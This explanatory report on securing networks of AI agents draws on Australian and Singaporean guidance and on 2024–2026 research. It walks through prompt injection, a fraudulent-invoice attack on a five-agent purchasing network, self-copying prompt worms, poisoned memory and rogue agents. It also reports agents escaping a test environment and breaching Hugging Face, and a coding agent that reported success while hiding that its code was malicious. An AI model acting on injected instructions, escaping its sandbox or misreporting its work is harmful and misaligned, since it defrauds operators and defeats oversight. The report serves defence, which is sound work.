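# Securing networks of autonomous AI agents: cyber security guidance and government testing

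## AI agents, networks of agents and the meanings of "sandbox"

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools towards a goal. Language models, which also run chatbots, take in text and produce text. A tool is an outside function or service that the program can call, such as a database query, an email account or a payment service. If an agent misreads a request, it may delete a file or send money to the wrong company, whereas a chatbot would only give a wrong answer. Developers also connect agents so that one can hand work to another and act on the result. Two or more agents that exchange messages, data or tasks form an agent network, known in official guidance as a multi-agent system.

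The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written by six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations to manage agents within their existing cyber security frameworks because agents run on ordinary software and networks. It also warns that security tools and standards for agents are still immature. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025), by the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore and FAR.AI, similarly says that conventional controls are necessary for agents but not sufficient.

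### What an agent consists of

The model is one component of an agent. Ordinary software feeds it text and acts on its output. The operator (the organisation that runs the agent) writes instructions that set the goal and the rules, and often a trigger, a condition that starts the agent, such as the arrival of an email. Each tool has a written description, and the model selects tools partly based on these descriptions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that models select tools with persuasive descriptions more often, so the descriptions matter for security.

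Memory consists of notes and records that the program stores and later gives back to the model, which by itself retains nothing between calls. Protocols are shared message formats through which agents reach tools and other agents, such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Agent2Agent (A2A). Permissions are the accounts and access rights under which an agent's tools run. They are part of the surrounding systems, so instructing an agent never to open the payroll file does not remove its access to that file.

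For example, an agent that handles supplier invoices might start when an email arrives. The program gathers the operator's instructions, the email, any stored notes on the supplier and the list of tools, and joins them into one text, called the context. The model processes the context and returns a request, such as a search of the contract database for the supplier's name. The model cannot search the database itself, so ordinary software receives the request, runs the search if the agent's account has permission, and adds the result to the context. The model then processes the longer context and returns its next request, which might be another search or a payment. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer instead of a tool request, or the program reaches a limit on steps, time or cost.

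The software between the model's request and the tool is a natural place for a security check, because a check there need not depend on the model's judgement. The model's context is a weaker place, because it holds the operator's rules alongside outside text such as a stranger's email. One good run is also limited evidence of how an agent will behave. The same agencies point out that an agent may act differently on prompts that appear identical, partly because the model's output involves chance.

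### One agent or several

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical company that gives the whole purchasing job to one agent. To reduce friction, the company grants the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract files. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow gains all of that access and can then change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because every action ran under the trusted agent's identity.

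As one remedy, the agencies recommend using separate agents for different functions, with strict controls on each handoff. They suggest roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator". An agent that reads documents then does not need permission to make payments. However, the receiving agent must interpret the message in each handoff, and every additional agent adds an identity and a set of permissions to manage.

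The number of channels to monitor depends on the network's layout. In a coordinator design, one agent splits the task, assigns the parts to the others and collects their results. The other agents do not communicate with each other, so a network of *n* agents has *n* − 1 channels. In a swarm, every agent can message every other, which gives *n*(*n* − 1)/2 channels. With five agents, a coordinator design has 4 channels and a swarm has 10; with twenty, the numbers are 19 and 190. The coordinator design lets the operator log and check messages in one place, but whoever gains control of the coordinator can send instructions to the entire network. A swarm has no central agent and may keep working when one member fails, but a false statement can reach an agent by several routes and appear to be independently confirmed.

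Many real systems will fall between these designs, and the number of agents can change. Some agents can create sub-agents for part of a task while they work, so a diagram drawn before deployment may leave out agents that are created later.

### Four levels of autonomy

The chip and software company NVIDIA devised a scale based on whether an engineer can draw a complete diagram at all. Its *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security* sorts systems by how freely a model can determine the course of the work after a single user request. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore adopted the scale in *Securing Agentic AI*, an addendum to its guidelines on securing AI systems. The agency consulted the public on the addendum from October to December 2025.

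At level 0, each request leads to a single call to one model, as when an employee pastes in an invoice and asks for a summary. A level 1 system makes several calls, always in the same order. For example, it might extract the amount, translate the description, and then file both. At level 2, the model can choose between branches, such as one for goods and one for services, but only at points the designer set in advance, and the work never returns to an earlier point. At level 3, the model decides when and how to call tools or other models, can revise its plan, and decides when to return control to the user. The invoice agent described above is at level 3 because its cycle of requests is open-ended.

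The number of possible paths grows sharply between level 2 and level 3. A level 1 system has exactly one path. A level 2 system with three successive decision points and two branches at each has at most 2³ = 8 paths, few enough for an analyst to examine them all. A level 3 agent that can call any of four tools at each step can make ten calls in 4¹⁰ sequences, a little over a million, and twenty calls in about 1.1 trillion. A limit on the number of steps makes the total finite but still far too large to inspect. These counts also leave out differences in the text passed between tools, which can change with every run. NVIDIA concludes that designers generally can neither list the possible paths in advance nor predict which one a given input will produce.

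In a level 1 system, the designer can see whether untrusted text ever reaches the payment tool and can reorder the steps if it does. The designer loses this control in a level 3 system, where almost any data that enters early may influence almost anything that happens later.

A higher autonomy level does not always mean higher risk. NVIDIA's engineers attribute most of the risk to an agent's tools, and they count completing a purchase and sending an email among the sensitive actions. A level 3 agent without sensitive tools can do little more than misinform people, while a level 1 system can use a sensitive tool fairly safely if untrusted input stays clearly separate from it. NVIDIA therefore assesses tools separately from autonomy. The AI software company Hugging Face combines the two in the scale for its smolagents library, which gives a quicker overall rating. Separate assessment seems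 better for security work because a designer can then reduce risk by either simplifying the flow or using weaker tools.

The level describes the whole chain of work that follows a request, so rating each agent in a network separately is not enough. Two agents may each be at level 2, with fixed branches and no loops, but if each can return work to the other, the pair contains a loop and belongs at level 3.

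### Prompt injection and least privilege

Prompt injection means planting instructions in an agent's input to make it act against the intent of its user or operator. It is indirect when the instructions are in content that the agent reads while working. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that monitors an inbox and downloads malware because a phishing email contains a hidden or disguised command. The attacker does not need access to the inbox to send that email.

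In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user who types the manipulative text. NVIDIA considers this the less serious form because it usually affects only that user's own session. Direct and indirect injection both work because a language model receives commands and data as text, with no reliable boundary between them, whereas conventional software can keep them in separate channels. To do harm, an attack still needs a way for the attacker's text to reach the model and a downstream action that the text can trigger.

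Least privilege limits an agent's downstream actions by giving it only the access its present task needs. A calendar assistant arranging a meeting for one employee should see only that employee's calendar. The agencies cite a bot that can see everybody's meeting data as a typical case of too much access. Least privilege does not prevent prompt injection, but a hijacked assistant with access to one calendar can leak only that calendar. Access that was right for last month's task may be too broad for today's, and a check that runs only when the system starts will miss the change.

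### A purchasing network of five agents

Suppose that a manufacturer divides its invoice work among five agents in a coordinator design.

| Agent | What it can read | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Intake agent | Supplier emails and attachments in one shared inbox | Send the coordinator a summary with supplier, invoice number, amount and bank account |
| Coordinator | Summaries and replies from the other four agents | Plan the work and assign tasks; it cannot open the inbox, the contract database or the bank account |
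| Records agent | Contracts and the supplier register, including the bank account on file | Answer questions from the coordinator; it cannot change a record |
| Payments agent | Payment tasks from the coordinator | Pay suppliers from one company account |
| Checking agent | The invoice summary, contract terms and proposed payment, as the coordinator forwards them | Return an approval or a rejection with a reason |

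Normally, a supplier emails an invoice for £4,200 and the intake agent extracts the details. The coordinator asks the records agent for the contract, receives the agreed price and the bank account on file, and forwards everything to the checking agent. If the figures match, the checking agent approves the invoice and the coordinator tells the payments agent to pay. If they do not match, the coordinator may send the intake agent back to the attachment or ask the records agent for a later amendment. The network is at level 3 because the coordinator's model determines which of these steps to take, and how often.

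In the roles the agencies suggest, the coordinator is the orchestrator, the intake and records agents are readers, and the payments agent is the actuator. The agencies also recommend a secondary agent to validate tasks against policy before they are carried out, and the checking agent does this.

The design mostly follows the principle of least privilege. Only the intake agent reads what outsiders write, and only the payments agent can move money. But the records agent can read every contract, even though each task concerns one supplier. The checking agent sees only what the coordinator forwards, so it cannot compare the summary with the original email. The payment tool does not verify that an approval exists, and the payments agent relies on the coordinator's report that it does. A more basic question is whether the manufacturer should run this network at all. The Australian Signals Directorate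 and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and unsupervised payments are hard to describe that way.

### Three things called a sandbox

A manufacturer that wants to try a network of AI agents before trusting it with money will be told to use a sandbox. The word has at least three meanings in this field, and each kind of sandbox offers different assurances.

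To an engineer, a sandbox is an isolated test environment meant to stop an agent under test from affecting outside systems. For the purchasing network, it might contain a copy of the inbox, invented contracts and a payment tool that moves no money. Any company can build one without asking a public authority, and the isolation may fail. *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the AI company OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped their testing environment and breached Hugging Face. The article doesn't mention a public body as a partner in that test or a regulator waiving any rule for it.

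A government-run sandbox is a time-limited programme in which public bodies run or co-run trials under agreed safeguards. Three Singapore agencies and Google ran one from August 2025. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* (2026) gives its purpose as learning how agents operate in real-world settings and does not mention relief from any rule. A programme called a sandbox may run some of its tests in an isolated environment, but it does not have to.

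In law, "sandbox" usually refers to a regulatory sandbox, a programme set up in law or by a regulator in which firms try products under supervision, sometimes with relief from rules. National authorities in the European Union have until 2 August 2027 to establish at least one for AI, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* adds that the EU's AI Office may set up another at EU level. Utah already has one, and companies there can seek limited, temporary relief from specific state rules, according to FOX 13 News's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*.

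Utah's agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company whose AI renews existing prescriptions for real patients, shows how far a regulatory sandbox can be from a technical enclosure. State and federal laws technically do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah officials waived those requirements and the federal drug regulator signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). About three months after the service went live, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and described the pilot as still in its first phase, in which a licensed practitioner must authorise every request. That approval, rather than a technical barrier between the AI and the outside world, provides the protection at this stage.

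The company, not the state, runs the trial. Under the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the regulatory relief lasts 12 months and Doctronic is fully responsible for operating and monitoring the service. The state expressly declines to endorse the product. It waives no cyber security, privacy or data protection law, and Doctronic remains subject to all federal, state and local laws that the agreement does not expressly relax. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three further pilots that the office announced on 5 October 2026, each with its own list of state rules that the licensing authority will not enforce.

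The Doctronic agreement treats technical isolation as separate from the regulatory sandbox. As part of the company's cyber security duties, it must keep the test environments for its data systems apart from the production systems that serve patients. The state would not have needed to require this if the regulatory sandbox were itself a technically isolated environment.

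## How attacks and errors spread between agents

Emails, web pages and documents can mislead a single agent. In a network, messages from other agents can mislead it too, and those messages may repeat what an outsider wrote. An agent with no direct access to outside text can therefore still act on an attacker's words. Connections between agents also combine permissions that the designer kept separate. In the purchasing network, for example, every invoice carries information from the intake agent to the payments agent.

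### A malicious invoice in the purchasing network

Suppose an attacker emails the manufacturer, posing as a real supplier. The attached invoice is for £4,200, the contract price, but lists the attacker's bank account. The attachment also includes a fake internal notice stating that the manufacturer's accounts team has already verified the new account.

The intake agent reads the attachment and sends the coordinator the supplier's name, the invoice number, the amount and the bank account, plus a note that the change of account is verified. The note presents the sender's claim as fact, although the manufacturer had assumed that the agent would attribute claims in an email to the sender.

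The coordinator cannot open the inbox, so it cannot see that the note came from the sender. The system is designed to treat everything in the intake agent's messages as that agent's own findings. Once the attacker's sentence is in the summary, the coordinator has no more basis for rejecting it than for rejecting the invoice number.

Next, the coordinator asks the records agent for the contract, and the agent returns the correct price and the old bank account, as it should. The manufacturer assumed that a conflict between the supplier register and an invoice would stop the payment, but no software rule enforces this. The coordinator's model has to interpret the conflict, and the attacker's note contains an innocent explanation for it.

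The coordinator forwards the invoice summary, the contract terms and the proposed payment to the checking agent. It may leave out the old account as outdated. The checking agent approves the payment because the price matches and the new account comes with a verification note. All of the checking agent's evidence passes through a coordinator that the attacker has already misled, so the assumption that the check is independent fails.

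Finally, the coordinator tells the payments agent that the payment is approved. The payments agent assumes that this report proves the approval was sound, and sends £4,200 to the attacker. The attacker has turned it into a confused deputy, a trusted agent that uses its authority for someone who lacks it.

The attacker sent a single email, and no agent exceeded its permissions. But the attack could succeed only if all of these assumptions failed. If the payment tool had rejected any account missing from the supplier register, it would have stopped the fraud regardless of what the agents had told each other.

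### Instructions that copy themselves

The false note travels because each agent passes information on as part of its normal work. Other attacks add an instruction to repeat the attacker's text, so that every agent that obeys becomes a new source. In 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated this with Morris II, an experimental worm named after a self-copying program that spread across the early internet in 1988. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) describes the set-up as a simulated company email system in which each mail client had a language model that could look up stored text. The self-copying prompt moved through the system and set off a chain of confidential data extraction. How well it worked depended on the model and the lookup system's settings.

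In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) studied the attack within a single application, where agents pass work down a chain. One agent read an email, PDF or web page, and later agents planned, summarised and edited. They compared a self-copying prompt with one that lacked the copying instruction. When each agent saw only part of the message history, the plain prompt had little success beyond two agents, while the self-copying prompt could spread further down the chain.

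Data theft required several agents to retrieve, pass on and send out information. When all agents shared the full message history, the plain prompt did better at this in longer chains than the self-copying prompt, probably because each agent could do its share of the theft without also reproducing the prompt. GPT-4o ignored the attack more often than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo did, but it carried out the instructions more accurately once compromised.

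Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns in which agents met in random pairs, starting with one compromised agent. The attack reached all ten agents in the smallest town by turn 4.7 on average, and all twenty in the second smallest by turn 6.3, so doubling the population added only about a third to the time. The attack spread quickly at first and slowed as fewer uncompromised agents remained, a pattern known as logistic growth.

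As a defence, the researchers labelled each message with the name of the agent that sent it. The label alone cut the attack success rate by only 5%. In the purchasing network, such a label would correctly identify the intake agent as the sender of a summary, but would not show the coordinator that one sentence in it came from a stranger's email. Combining the label with a symbol that marks agent text stopped every attack in the test. But the researchers wrote these attacks by hand, and warn that automatically generated ones may get through.

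### False reports and altered messages

Agents exchange status reports and error messages as well as results, and a coordinator uses them to decide what happens next. Triedman and colleagues exploited this by placing a false error message in a web page or file. The agent that opened it passed the error to the coordinator, which tried to fix the supposed problem by having the attacker's code run.

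Researchers tested three open-source frameworks for building agent networks, using models from OpenAI and Google. Averaged across models, a malicious web page caused agents to run harmful code in 45% to 64% of trials, depending on the framework and the method of coordination. Earlier prompt injection templates succeeded in at most 1% of trials. Newer models have replaced those in the study, so these rates are a poor guide to current products.

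In several runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings into it, but reported success to the coordinator without mentioning the danger. The coordinator then ordered it to run the code. The coding agent might have scored well if tested alone.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an attacker with access to the communication channel could alter, replay or spoof messages between agents. These attacks do not require fooling a model. In the purchasing network, the attacker could alter a message to change the bank account after the checking agent has approved the payment. Replaying a genuine payment task could make the network pay £4,200 twice. Spoofing, which means forging a message in another agent's name, could bypass the check.

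Conventional security helps here, but better models would not, because the payments agent responds correctly to the message it receives. A digital signature shows who sent a message and whether anyone changed it, and a unique task number reveals a repeated message. Neither measure would stop the fraudulent invoice, because the genuine coordinator sends that message and only its content is false.

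### Poisoned memory and rogue agents

If the intake agent saves a note that the supplier's new account is verified, the fraud can continue even after someone deletes the original email, because the note remains. The next month, an honest invoice with the supplier's real account looks suspicious. If all five agents share a memory, a single false entry also reaches every agent that looks it up, without any message between agents.

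The effect of stored attack text depends on when the software loads it. In Lee and Tiwari's simulated town, agents retrieved three memories at a time, chosen partly by how important a language model rated them. GPT-4o rated the attack text 1.94 out of 10 on average, and 10 when the text included an instruction to give it the highest rating. Without that instruction, the attack died out after three turns because higher-rated memories displaced the attack text.

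*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether self-copying instructions could spread along chains of agents that lost their conversation history after each session. Some agents saved the instructions in a file that the software automatically loads with their standing instructions, and these agents compromised the next agent in 55% of attempts. Agents that saved the text in other files succeeded in only 17%, mostly because they did not try to pass it on in the next session. Giving an agent write access to its own standing instructions is therefore particularly dangerous.

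A rogue agent acts outside its assigned role because of an attack or a malfunction. It can cause more trouble than a poisoned document because it can answer questions, change its approach and keep sending messages. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list stolen credentials, supply chain tampering and model manipulation among the ways an agent can be compromised. They warn that such an agent can exploit other agents' trust and spread harmful plans among them. OpenAI says its models communicated through unauthorised channels during the test that led to the Hugging Face breach.

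*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how readily an agent continues another's misconduct. The researchers, from the Chinese technology company Tencent, built 20 scenarios in which a tested agent could take prohibited actions. The agents caused harm in 0% to 5% of cases on normal tasks, but in 40% to 95% when they inherited another agent's half-finished unsafe work and an instruction to continue. This was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when they were asked directly to do the same harm, which suggests that agents give weight to work already in progress.

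The researchers inserted unsafe work generated by a modified model as if it were the agent's own history. An ordinary message from another agent may influence the agent less. The experiment covers only one handoff, so it does not show that misconduct would keep spreading through a network without further intervention. The result still weakens the case for approving agents based only on their behaviour in normal tasks.

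### Errors and loops without an attacker

Suppose a supplier sends a reminder for an invoice that the manufacturer has already paid. The intake agent misreads one digit of the invoice number, so the coordinator treats the reminder as a new invoice. The checking agent approves it because the price and bank account are correct. The payments agent then pays the invoice a second time because the false output it received looked plausible.

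Even small error rates add up along a chain of agents. If each of five steps is correct 98% of the time, errors are independent, and no later step catches them, the whole chain is correct about 90% of the time (0.98⁵). Of 1,000 invoices, about 96 would contain a mistake. Later steps can catch errors only if they see evidence that the earlier agent did not produce.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical network in which a small coordination flaw leads to a security breach. The agents repeatedly revise their plans and hand off vague subtasks, until tool calls and messages strain the system. When some parts fail, agents invent the missing outputs, and other agents accept them as true. Under these conditions, one agent selects a malicious or misconfigured tool, which feeds harmful instructions back into the network.

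A loop that repeats one task uses resources at a steady rate, but one that splits every task in two doubles the work each round, so one task becomes 1,024 after ten rounds. Attackers can cause loops deliberately. Wu and colleagues cite an attack called CORBA, in which apparently harmless instructions make agents exchange endless unproductive messages. A filter that looks for malicious wording may miss these instructions, but a limit on rounds, messages or spending works against both accidental and deliberate loops.

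### A simple model of spread

Epidemiologists use the reproduction number, R, for the average number of people that one infected person infects. Suppose that a compromised agent sends malicious instructions to *k* others, each of which obeys with probability *p*, and that each agent that obeys then does the same. On average, one compromised agent compromises R = *kp* others.

If each compromised agent compromises an average of R others in the next round, one compromised agent leads to an expected R new compromises in the first round, R² in the second and R³ in the third. If R is below 1, these numbers shrink, and the expected total, including the first agent, is 1/(1 − R).

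| Agents reached (*k*) | Chance that each obeys (*p*) | R | Expected outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.3 | 1.2 | Growth is possible |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | About 5 agents affected in all |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | About 2.5 agents affected in all |

Papadopoulos and colleagues express the same threshold in terms of *k*, the number of others each agent interacts with. An attack tends to grow if *k* is more than 1/*p*, which is about 3.3 when *p* = 0.3. An operator can reduce *k* by removing connections, but *p* depends on how models respond to attacks that nobody has written yet.

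An attack can die out even when R is above 1. With *k* = 4 and *p* = 0.3, there is a 24% chance (0.7⁴) that all four recipients refuse and the attack stops immediately. It can also die out later. The total probability that it dies out, *q*, satisfies *q* = (0.7 + 0.3*q*)⁴, which gives about 0.6. An operator who ran three trials would see the attack die out in all three about one time in five, and might wrongly conclude that the network was safe.

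The formula also assumes an unlimited supply of new agents with the same number of contacts. The purchasing network has only five agents, and only the coordinator has four contacts. Suppose an attack starts at the intake agent and *p* is 0.3 on every link. The coordinator obeys with probability 0.3, and each of the other three agents with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The expected total is 1 + 0.3 + (3 × 0.09) = 1.57 compromised agents. If the attack starts at the coordinator instead, the expected total is 1 + (4 × 0.3) = 2.2. In a swarm of five, the expected total is about 3.1, because the attack can reach each agent by several routes. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) also cites research in which the network's layout affected how false information spread.

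Agents that share a model may not respond independently. Suppose that all five agents run on the same model, and that 30% of attack messages work on every agent while 70% work on none. The average value of *p* is still 0.3, but 30% of attacks take over the entire network and the rest stop at the first agent, so the expected total is (0.3 × 5) + (0.7 × 1) = 2.2. The total is the same for the coordinator design and the swarm. Under this extreme assumption, removing connections helps only if it cuts some agents off completely.

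*Contagion Networks* (2026) replaces the single number R with a matrix of how strongly each agent influences every other. Growth depends on the matrix's spectral radius, which measures how much repeated rounds of influence amplify a signal. In fully connected networks, a cascade occurs if the spectral radius exceeds 1. The experiments tracked the preferences of AI evaluators, not attacks, but the results support the concern about shared models. The spectral radius was 1.498 when all agents had neutral instructions and 1.299 when their instructions differed, so the shared model contributed more to the spread than the instructions did.

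### Experiments on agent networks in 2026

Papadopoulos and colleagues, mostly from the AI company Anthropic and its fellowship programme, tested teams of six coding agents as well as the chains described above. One agent in each team was given a belief and the goal of spreading it. An AI model had refined the wording over several generations, keeping the versions that spread best. The other agents adopted the belief much less often when the compromised agent could reach only one of them, which could then reach the rest.

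Texts advocating AI supremacy spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, but not among agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless beliefs spread more easily. When agents passed texts along a chain, texts that made them carry out an action had a fairly constant success rate from one agent to the next, largely because the texts included instructions to copy them exactly. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5 in this test, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted completely. A model's resistance in one setting is therefore weak evidence that it will resist in another.

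Adding a brief warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's standing instructions made it almost completely immune, even when the researchers tried to evolve texts that would overcome the warning. Some warned agents persuaded the compromised agent to delete the text. The attack also failed in a replica of a social network for agents, where unrelated posts diluted the message. It succeeded there only when the researchers combined it with a conventional malicious script. They call the risk "real but currently limited".

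*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) gives more cause for concern. Researchers from the University of Cambridge and other institutions simulated personal assistants that had private memories and could not contact each other. Information passed between them only when their users shared documents. The attack started with a single poisoned document. For the attack to spread, an assistant that read the document had to remember a goal from it and pass that goal on in something it later wrote for its user. The goals ranged from a preference for a soft drink to repeatedly running software of the attacker's choice.

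In the main experiment, the assistant also sent each new document to an outside service run by the attacker, which inserted a clean copy of the attack. Many self-copying texts weaken as agents shorten and rephrase them, and inserting a clean copy each time avoided this problem. Because the attack relied on this service, the main results apply only to assistants that can send files to unknown internet addresses.

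The researchers developed a separate attack for each of four models and tested it on 36 new workflows with 3 to 12 assistants. They also ran longer simulations with 30 assistants and three poisoned documents.

| Model | Assistants that adopted the goal, main test | Runs in which the attack made at least four successive hops | Chance of adoption after reading an infected document | Assistants affected in the 30-assistant runs |
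|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 24% | 69% | 60–80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 44% | 76% | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 61% | 94% | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 76% | 100% | 90–100% |

Even the most resistant model usually adopted the goal after reading an infected document. At an adoption rate of 69%, an infected assistant needs to expose only about 1.45 new readers on average for R to reach 1. The limited number of infected documents held the attack back. When an uninfected assistant opened a document, the chance that the document was infected ranged from 18% to 55%, depending on the model.

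In the large simulations, assistants infected early on each passed the infection to 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. This average, R, fell below 1 as uninfected assistants ran out, as the simple model predicts for a finite network. But about 53% of infected assistants infected no others, while the most active 20% caused 69% of transmissions. One document kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps and accounted for 22 of the 30 infections in its run. Clearing an assistant's memory would not end such an outbreak, because the assistant could read the document again.

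Because of this concentration, screening the most widely read documents could prevent a large share of infections. The researchers also tested a classifier that checks whether a new memory contains instructions from someone other than the user. It caught every infected memory from the main attack but wrongly flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones. The assistant software in the experiments used none of these checks by default, so the infection rates are for largely undefended systems.

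The attack was hard to develop for some models. The researchers needed 4,002 development jobs for GPT-5.6 Luna, and they abandoned the search for Grok 4.6 after 571 because of the cost. They argue that stronger models will make such attacks more expensive but not impossible. They also cite an OpenAI report that self-copying injections emerged during adversarial training of its models and spread into emails, files and workplace chat messages. OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tools.

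### Does securing each agent secure the network?

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), interacting agents create problems that go beyond traditional cyber security and AI safety frameworks. False information, privacy breaches and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) can spread rapidly through a network. If this is right, an operator could secure every agent separately and still have an insecure network. The experiments by Triedman and colleagues support this conclusion, since some networks ran harmful code after individual agents had refused to produce it or recognised the danger.

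A sceptic could reply that these are ordinary faults of distributed systems, in which programs on several computers work together. Engineers have long dealt with replayed messages, runaway retries and failures that cascade from one component to the next. Triedman and colleagues trace the confused deputy problem to a 1988 paper. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise using existing security frameworks for agents, which fits this view. Engineers also know that a system can be unsound even when each of its components is sound, so the claim about securing each agent is not new either.

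The sceptic is right that conventional remedies exist for altered messages, replays and loops. The comparison with conventional software works less well for the content of messages. A conventional payment program expects an account number in a fixed field and rejects anything else, but software cannot reject the false note about the verified account in the same way, because the note is a normal sentence. Backup components are also less useful when one text can mislead all of them.

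However, the warning that Papadopoulos and colleagues tested worked on individual agents, and it stopped nearly all spread. In the simple model, it reduced *p*, and therefore R, to close to zero. Securing each agent can therefore be enough when an attack contains an open request to pass it on, but not against the fraudulent invoice, which contains no such request and gives a warned agent little to recognise.

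Changes to the network itself can help in such cases. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports tests of 14 ways to attack a network of six agents. Four architectural defences together reduced the success rate of injections from 31.2% to 4.2%. At that rate, an attacker who made twenty independent attempts would still have about a 58% chance of succeeding at least once.

Defences can also make a network less useful. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research in which measures to stop malicious instructions from spreading made agents cooperate less well. In the purchasing network, a rule that blocks every change of bank account would stop the fraudulent invoice, but it would also stop payments to honest suppliers that have changed banks. Someone at the manufacturer would then have to call each supplier on a number already on file.

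## What national guidance adds for AI agents

Governments have mostly added advice on AI agents to their existing security requirements for computer systems and, in some cases, to their general guidance on AI. Nearly all of the advice on agents is voluntary. Older defences can still work when agents are involved. For example, calling a supplier on a known number helps prevent invoice fraud whether a clerk or an AI agent processed the invoice.

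The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list prerequisites for organisations that plan to introduce agents. Most would suit any business software. An organisation should give each account only the access it needs, check that messages are fresh and unaltered, manage the risks of third-party software, and rehearse its response to an incident. A manufacturer that does all this before it builds a network of purchasing agents has already dealt with replayed payment tasks.

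The agencies also advise organisations to include only components that the owner fully understands, along with any outside effects they may trigger. This prerequisite is harder to meet, because the agencies elsewhere describe agents' decisions as opaque and their actions as hard to reproduce. Taken literally, it would rule out the language model at the centre of every agent. A more workable reading is that the owner must understand what each component can reach and change, since an engineer can list a model's permissions without being able to explain its reasoning.

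The agencies also accept that rules written for people do not always work for agents. For example, many companies require two employees to approve a large payment, because one misleading letter is unlikely to deceive both. Two agents that run on the same model and read the same summary offer much less protection. The company can keep its rule, but it should give the second agent different evidence or have a person give the second approval.

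### How Singapore's addendum works

In October 2024, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore published two documents on securing all kinds of AI systems. The Guidelines set out principles for each stage of a system's life, and the Companion Guide gives practical measures for applying them. The agency's addendum on agents, which became final on 17 June 2026, supplements both. A measure missing from the addendum may appear in the older documents, so system owners should read all three together. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) describes the addendum's controls as voluntary.

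The approach starts with a four-step risk assessment. The owner identifies the risks, decides which to address first, chooses and implements controls, and decides whether to accept or further reduce the remaining risk. For the first step, the agency suggests mapping the agent's workflow to find points where an attacker could exploit a weakness. In the purchasing network, the map would show a path from a stranger's email, through the intake agent and the coordinator, to the company's bank account. It would also show that the records agent has no direct contact with outsiders.

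For the second step, suppose the manufacturer expects ten fraudulent invoices a year and guesses that three would succeed. At £4,200 each, the expected loss is £12,600. It also expects 20 accidental double payments of £4,200 and thinks it can recover 95% of the money, which leaves a loss of £4,200. Fraud therefore ranks first, but if only one fraudulent invoice in twenty would succeed, its expected loss falls to £2,100 and double payments rank first instead. Nobody has reliable success rates for attacks that do not exist yet, so an owner should check whether a different guess would change the ranking.

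In the third step, the manufacturer might change the payment tool to reject any bank account that isn't in the supplier register. The fourth step addresses the remaining risk that an attacker could persuade an employee to change the register. The manufacturer might accept that risk for small suppliers and require a phone call for large ones.

The addendum combines baseline controls for agents in general with further controls for particular capabilities. An agent that reads outside documents needs protection against hidden instructions, while one that makes payments needs spending limits. This saves effort because an agent that cannot run code does not need the controls for it. CrowdStrike's *Request for Comment Response* (2025), the security software company's reply to the agency's public consultation, praises the emphasis on capabilities.

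In a network, however, an owner who assesses each agent separately can miss a dangerous combination of capabilities, such as when the intake agent reads text from strangers and the payments agent can access money. The workflow map shows these combinations, so the owner should draw it before assigning controls to individual agents.

Singapore's Companion Guide also divides the work among decision makers, AI practitioners and cyber security practitioners. At the manufacturer, the head of purchasing might decide which payments the network may make, the engineers who build it would implement the limits, and the security team would try to get around them. If the engineers also set the limits, nobody responsible for the money has accepted the remaining risk.

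### Client onboarding as an example

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore illustrates its method with systems at different levels of autonomy, including coding assistants, automated fraud detection and automated client onboarding, in which a business such as a bank checks and accepts new customers.

Suppose a bank's onboarding system reads an applicant's documents, compares the name with a sanctions list, records the result of an identity check and opens an account. The applicant supplies the documents, so untrusted text enters at the first step. If the agent that reads them can also record the identity check as complete, a criminal might be able to open an account by hiding an instruction in a scanned letter.

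The bank could have conventional software record the result of the identity check and give the agent read-only access to it. The agent could still misread an address, but it could not change a failed check to a passed one. Or the agent could prepare a file for an employee, who would decide whether to open the account. This would make the system less autonomous, but an employee who saw only the agent's summary would have the same problem as the checking agent in the purchasing network.

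A fraud detection system has a different weak point. Criminals can write text into the payment references it examines, and they benefit if the agent does nothing. Requiring approval before the agent acts would not help, because the harm comes from a missing alert. The bank would need to check a sample of the transactions the agent let through.

### What companies asked for in the consultation

Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, announced the draft addendum on 22 October 2025, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CSA Releases An Addendum To Support System Owners In Securing Agentic AI* (2025). The consultation closed on 31 December, and the final version followed about five and a half months later.

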